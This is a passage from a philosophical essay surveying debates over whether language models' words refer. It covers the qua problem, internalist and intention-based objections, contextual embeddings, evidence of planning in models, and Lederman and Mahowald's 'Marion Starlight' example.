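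Ostertag then tries to repair the account for the externalist by appealing to deference to chemists. Chemists say "water" when H₂O is present, but oxygen is always present then too. Their usage would distinguish the two if they said "water" only around pure samples of H₂O and didn't restrict it to pure samples of oxygen, but they also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is impure. The externalist could count only chemists' scientific communications, but would then have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to just those uses, without appealing to the speakers' beliefs or abilities. Even scientific usage varies. A chemist who wants more warm water to keep a reaction at the right temperature will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, whereas one running an isotopically sensitive experiment means something more specific by "water".

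One might object that history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O without explaining why it doesn't refer to something else. Ostertag replies that citing the history no longer explains the reference once everybody knows that oxygen is in the history too. That reply seems right if the aim is a complete theory of reference.

### Does the oxygen problem matter for models?

Philosophers call this difficulty the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", and it is older than language models. An echidna is also a mammal and a vertebrate, so someone who points at one and names it must somehow be naming it as an echidna. Putnam calls both substances in his Twin Earth story liquids, which suggests one solution. If people named "this liquid", they didn't name oxygen. Many philosophers accept that causal contact fixes reference only with the help of some such description. In contrast, *Is There a “Qua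 Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* (*Erkenntnis*, 2021) argues that the problem is an illusion and that people can fix reference by causal contact alone.

This dispute is about how people fix a word's reference in the first place. Koch separates that from transmission, in which later speakers take over a word that already refers. Models almost always need only transmission. They can't name anything by pointing at it, and although they could in principle introduce a name by description, "water" and "Peano" were in use long before models existed. If early speakers managed to name water and not oxygen, a child who learns the word from her parents doesn't have to do it again, and on the face of it, neither does a model. If those speakers failed, the word doesn't determinately refer to H₂O even when a chemist uses it, so the problem isn't specific to models.

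Mandelkern and Linzen could also reply that they write of histories of referential use, whereas Ostertag considers only causal involvement. People have often used "water" to talk about water, but not to talk about oxygen. This reply can't explain how words come to refer in the first place, because it assumes that the earlier uses referred. But that assumption is acceptable if the aim is only to explain how reference passes from the training text to the output.

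But this reply leaves open another objection. If naming water took more than causal contact, then passing the name on may also take more, and models may lack what is needed. Ostertag points out that for Kripke each link in the chain depends on an intention. He accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't need them, then nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring. So the oxygen problem is an objection to a simple theory of reference for people as well as models, and an argument against models in particular has to rest on what transmission requires.

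### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, responded to the bolder draft, which they read as a cautious "yes". As internalists, they explain meaning by what happens in the minds and brains of language users. In the framework they favour, a word is something like an instruction to the brain's systems for thinking and planning, and has no direct link to an object.

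Baggio and Murphy object first that the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", though Mandelkern and Linzen never say so. They think that words like "democracy" and "love" trace back to concepts, not to things in the world. Words like "here" and "I" depend on the speaker's situation, and it is hard to say where a model is.

This limits the argument without refuting it. The argument from form was supposed to show that none of a model's words refer, so it fails even if only names do. The limit may also be less strict than Baggio and Murphy suggest. Koch argues that words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", work much as "water" does, because people can introduce them with examples and extend them to other things of the same type. "Democracy" may work this way too, if democracies have enough in common. Mitchell Green has proposed an account meant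 to cover meaningful expressions in general, in which words keep their standard meaning if whatever produces them is sensitive to grammar. Koch rejects it in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, because a person who knows English may cough and make a sound just like "go" without using the word.

The words "I" and "here" are harder to explain by history. A community presumably passes on a rule for using them, for example that "I" stands for whoever is speaking. A model could inherit the rule, but we couldn't tell from that who, if anyone, is speaking.

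The objection about tokens seems weaker. Baggio and Murphy point out that the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such fragments have the kind of history that words have. But Luke's phone also turns his message into numbers before sending it, and nobody thinks that "Peano" loses its history as a result. The histories belong to the words people wrote, and the words a model prints can depend on those earlier words however the text is encoded in between.

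Baggio and Murphy also hold, following P. F. Strawson, that people refer and words do not. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give our language faculty exactly the same data, and the difference lies in us, because we suspect that Luke meant something. They ask how we know that a virus on the phone didn't produce the message. But if a virus did produce it, we were wrong to think that Luke had told us something, so the difference can't lie only in how we react. Mandelkern and Linzen can also appeal to Kripke's distinction between semantic and speaker's reference. If only speakers refer, it is difficult to say what goes wrong when someone calls Smith "Jones".

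A deeper objection is that even if outside facts determine what "Peano" refers to, something in the speaker's mind must determine that the word works as a name, and therefore that its history matters. Philosophers call this view meta-internalism. If models lack the relevant mental states, it is unclear what would make their "Peano" work as a name. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the minds of the people who established and maintain the practice are enough. But they give no argument for this, and it assumes that a speaker can inherit how a word works as well as what it refers to.

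Baggio and Murphy make a concession about names. They say the claim is valid once it is restricted to the right class of expressions, and they offer a practical reason for wanting it to be true. If a model generates a biography of Peano that includes the statement that he taught in Bologna, we want to be able to call that statement false without relying on how some reader interprets it. But later in the same reply they write that neither models nor their words can refer, so it isn't clear how much they have conceded.

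They then consider whether the characters that a model plays, rather than the model itself, might belong to our linguistic community. Users talk to a character, such as an assistant that summarises articles about electrons. Unlike a character in a science fiction novel, the assistant makes statements about actual electrons. If the assistant belongs to the community, "electron" and "Peano" could refer in its output, though "here" could not. Baggio and Murphy doubt that this works, because the characters have no more of the necessary mental structures than the model does.

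Baggio and Murphy answer that the summary is about electrons although nothing in it refers to them. On their view, a model's text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. That would let us call the claim about Bologna false. But the ants' trail would also be about Peano if a person had written it, so Baggio and Murphy need some other way to distinguish the model's text from the trail. They mention the internal states that allow models to sort texts by topic, which the ants presumably lack. The difference could also be the history that runs from Peano, through the people who wrote about him, to the sentence on the screen.

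## Must a speaker intend to refer, and can a language model do so?

That history runs through people who passed the name on, and Kripke holds that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. He imagines hearing "Napoleon" and deciding that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. The word reached him through the usual chain, but when he uses it for the aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor.

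Ostertag accepts that models' words could still refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### How much of an intention?

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of the requirement from a thin one. The thick version requires a speaker to intend the word to refer to whatever fits her main beliefs about the thing. Luke is a counterexample, because he refers to Peano even though his main belief about Peano fits Gödel. The thin version requires only that she intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen find this more plausible, as long as the intention can be implicit, since children use names successfully before they can say anything coherent about reference or speech communities.

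They say that ants lack even this lightweight intention, that Luke has it, and that models are a much harder case. In the models' favour, they point out that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and that models may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps them predict what comes next. Neither point is strong, since talk of the arm's intentions may be only a manner of speaking, and a detective can work out what a suspect intended without intending it herself. But they also warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, which seems fair. Anyone who says that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own, has to explain why this lightweight intention requires them.

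### Sita's bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have no meaning without intentions of the right kind, and that models lack even implicit intentions of that kind. They conclude that models' outputs mean nothing.

Their main example is a speaker called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though the other interpretation was more natural for everyone else. Intentions also seem to affect what is said in other cases. For example, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker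 is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Not every word is ambiguous or depends on context in this way, so they add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and people could use them in endlessly many ways. Conventions narrow the options, but a speaker must still be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, so it matters which English the speaker intends to speak.

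The general argument supports a weaker conclusion than the bat example does. An intention to speak British English covers thousands of words, so it is much like the thin intention that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. Only ambiguous cases require an intention about a specific word, and even there Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, and the earlier speaker's intention settles what she has reported. They think such cases are rare among people, but they might be normal for a model, if a model can defer to earlier speakers at all.

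Their notion of an implicit intention is undemanding. If a thought about the animal leads Sita to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. They deny that anything like this happens in a model. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so. They say that a model only calculates which tokens are likely to follow the question, and that if it has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in it that marks its numbers as standing for words.

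The argument from training is open to Piantadosi and Hill's general objection that a system's training objective doesn't settle what its internal states come to represent. For example, a model might predict directions well partly because it has stored which train goes where.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. They say that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. You take "bat" to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false, and you gain a true belief. This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the interpretation they choose is so often true. That explanation will presumably mention the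 people who wrote the training text about bats.

### Does "bat" always get the same vector?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their case with the empirical claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. They conclude that no internal state involving this vector could determine which one the output is about.

This is true only of the first step, when a model looks up a stored vector for each token, which is the same in every sentence. Each later layer revises that vector using other words in the text. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, showed this effect in an early Google model. They plotted the later vectors for "die" from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and found clear clusters for three of its meanings. They also averaged the vectors for each sense of many words and matched new occurrences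 to the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on a standard test of telling senses apart, compared with 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense.

BERT reads the words on both sides of a gap, whereas chatbots work from left to right. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the internal states for the same word in two contexts, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. A distance of 0 means that the two states point in the same direction. In Qwen, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones and then fell to 0.42. Word order alone doesn't explain the distance between states. In Llama's middle layers, it was 0.55 for words with two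 meanings, but only 0.22 for words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

Scott and colleagues then copied the state for a word from one context into the other and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens now matched the context the state came from. For words with unrelated meanings, 23–34% matched when they copied early-layer states, 66–79% for middle layers and 95–97% for late ones. Replacing a late state was bound to change the prediction, because a model computes its next-token prediction from the final state at that position. The middle-layer figure is therefore better evidence that the model uses the difference.

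These results support what Mandelkern and Linzen say about the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi". We can tell whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird without mentioning intentions, by looking at the word's later vectors, at whether the model gives other birds a higher probability, or simply at the surrounding text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could give up the claim about vectors and still reply that these are clues for an interpreter. Two clusters show that the model treats two uses of "bat" differently, but not that either cluster stands for an animal. That seems right, but it means that ambiguity is no longer a separate problem for models. The remaining question is whether their states are about anything, which Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by appealing to causal information and a history of selection.

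### Planning a word in advance

If an implicit intention is a state that leads a speaker to say something, it matters whether models have such states before they produce the words. Piantadosi and Hill conjectured in 2022 that models plan what they say. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote rhyming couplets, such as one whose lines end with "grab it" and "rabbit". Internal features for possible rhymes were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers at Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. By suppressing these features and activating others, the researchers could change how the line ended, but only if they intervened at the line break.

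Later work suggests that such planning is real but patchy. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering a model's internal states can change its rhyme, or its answer to a question, in many models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test, counting a state as a plan only if it helps cause both the later word and the words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" rather than "a" beforehand. But even large models seldom plan far ahead.

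So at least some models plan past the next token on some tasks. This helps show that a model can meet half of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement, since a state for "rabbit" leads the model to write "rabbit". They also require that the state be a thought about rabbits, and a plan to end a line with a certain string might not be one. The plan probably wasn't only about sound, since the word had to make sense after a line about a carrot, but a model could choose a word that fits because it has learned which words go together.

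Planning also doesn't show that a speaker meets Kripke's condition, which concerns whose use of the name the speaker is continuing. Someone can blurt out "Napoleon" with no plan and still refer to the emperor, while the aardvark's owner can plan a whole speech about "Napoleon" without referring to the emperor. The rhyming experiments don't test whose use of a name a model is continuing.

### Training in place of an intention

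The other possibility that Ostertag leaves open is that reference doesn't require deference. Koch comes close to this view when he assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer anyway.

Koch distinguishes borrowing a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks later uses refer as long as the speaker doesn't intend to depart from the use she picked up. A model without intentions trivially meets this condition. Borrowing requires more, because something must ensure that the speaker's future use continues the earlier one. In people, the intention to use the name as others do can ensure this. In a model, he says, training ensures it, because developers build models to use words as the training texts do. He thinks Kripke could agree, since Kripke's condition was meant to rule out cases like the aardvark, and building a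 system in which they can't happen also rules them out.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that Koch considers only explicit intentions and the absence of contrary ones, and leaves out implicit intentions, which are probably the most common kind. If a speaker used the name "Barack Obama" and then told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to Obama, even though she meets Koch's condition for later uses. Green also doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as in the training texts, since a person may call a beach ball red because she sees it, and a text-only model can't do that.

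The point about the beach ball doesn't seem to damage Koch's view much, since he needs only the word's reference to stay the same, not the rest of its use. A bigger difficulty is that aardvark cases do happen. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what to feed him, the chatbot's next "Napoleon" should not refer to the emperor. Koch can say that the model borrows this use from the user, since he allows borrowing within a chat. But then two chains lead to the same word, and he has to explain what connects a given use of "Napoleon" to one chain rather than the other. The context-dependent states that Scott and colleagues measured might do this, but then training alone would not determine what the word refers to.

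Green illustrates his own account, based on sensitivity to grammar, with a Swahili sentence. He can utter "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. But it's doubtful that grammar is enough. A process could respect grammar perfectly and still produce nonsense about serving "fighter hair into the blackmail", an example that Lederman and Mahowald use in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

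### The source of the information

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever revise externalism. They think that existing theories are too closely modelled on human beings, and in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* they propose a principle that doesn't mention attitudes. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, the principle is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. The idea goes back to Gareth Evans, who applied it to the information that people associate with a name. The information may be false, as long as it comes from the right object. If most of what a model absorbed under the name "Peano" comes from Peano, through many writers, the name denotes him.

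Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. A model's vector for the name may have no dominant source, or the source may be a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They again assume that the name has a single vector, which is true only at the input. But the example still counts against the principle as stated, because the customer probably wasn't in the training data. The principle would have to count information from the conversation too. Luke is also a problem for the principle, because his only information about Peano is a garbled report of something Gödel did, so its dominant source is arguably Gödel.

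Their deeper objection is that most effects don't represent their causes. Cappelen and Dever also hold that the right interpretation of a system is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge, which might help answer this objection. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but it isn't an English word.

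### Meaning at second hand

Lederman and Mahowald start from machines that nobody thinks have intentions. If the wind blows a page of a Shakespeare biography into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative meaning, and ask whether a language model's text could have it even when its sentences are new.

They build up to the answer with simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence means nothing, since only luck put the words together. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with a random one. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. In general, they say, new sentences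 can inherit meaning if the process that combines the words is causally sensitive to the right feature of the source text. They propose that this feature is intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by following the conventions of the language. Language models seem to qualify, because they produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would produce gibberish after training on gibberish.

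Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a variant of English that has the same sentences but very different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But speakers of this variant understand one another, so the example changes what the sentences mean without making them unintelligible. A photocopier would also treat the two languages alike, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning.

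### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a more serious problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person under that name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If so, the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text, where nobody uses it for him.

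Perhaps some human intention supplies the reference. They consider four candidates:

- The people who gave feedback in training. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without such training could do the task well enough too.
- The model's creators, as with a thermometer that displays a temperature nobody has ever thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred.
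- The user. A random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and they think the name would still refer.
- The reader. They find this the most promising, but it has to avoid giving meaning to the frog's croak.

On the usual theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it for a certain individual. Lederman and Mahowald therefore see three options: find a new theory of how names begin, deny that "Marion Starlight" refers, or accept that models have intentions. They have some sympathy for the second option but mostly explore the third. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Such an explanation predicts accurately in a wide range of situations and is easy to use. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches students and reads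 French. You can predict this far more easily by supposing that the model believes what you told it than by studying its parameters. Interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious to have intentions, so Lederman and Mahowald can take the invented name as some evidence that models have intentions while doubting that models are conscious.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept this, because for them an intention depends on the internal process that produces the words. The example gives a reason to look at that process, since much of GPT-4's description of its character also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined with him. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, the description alone may not explain why. Researchers could check whether features for "Robespierre" are active while a model writes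 about its invented character, as features for "rabbit" were active at the line break. Such features would connect the new name to "Robespierre", which people have used to talk about him since his lifetime.
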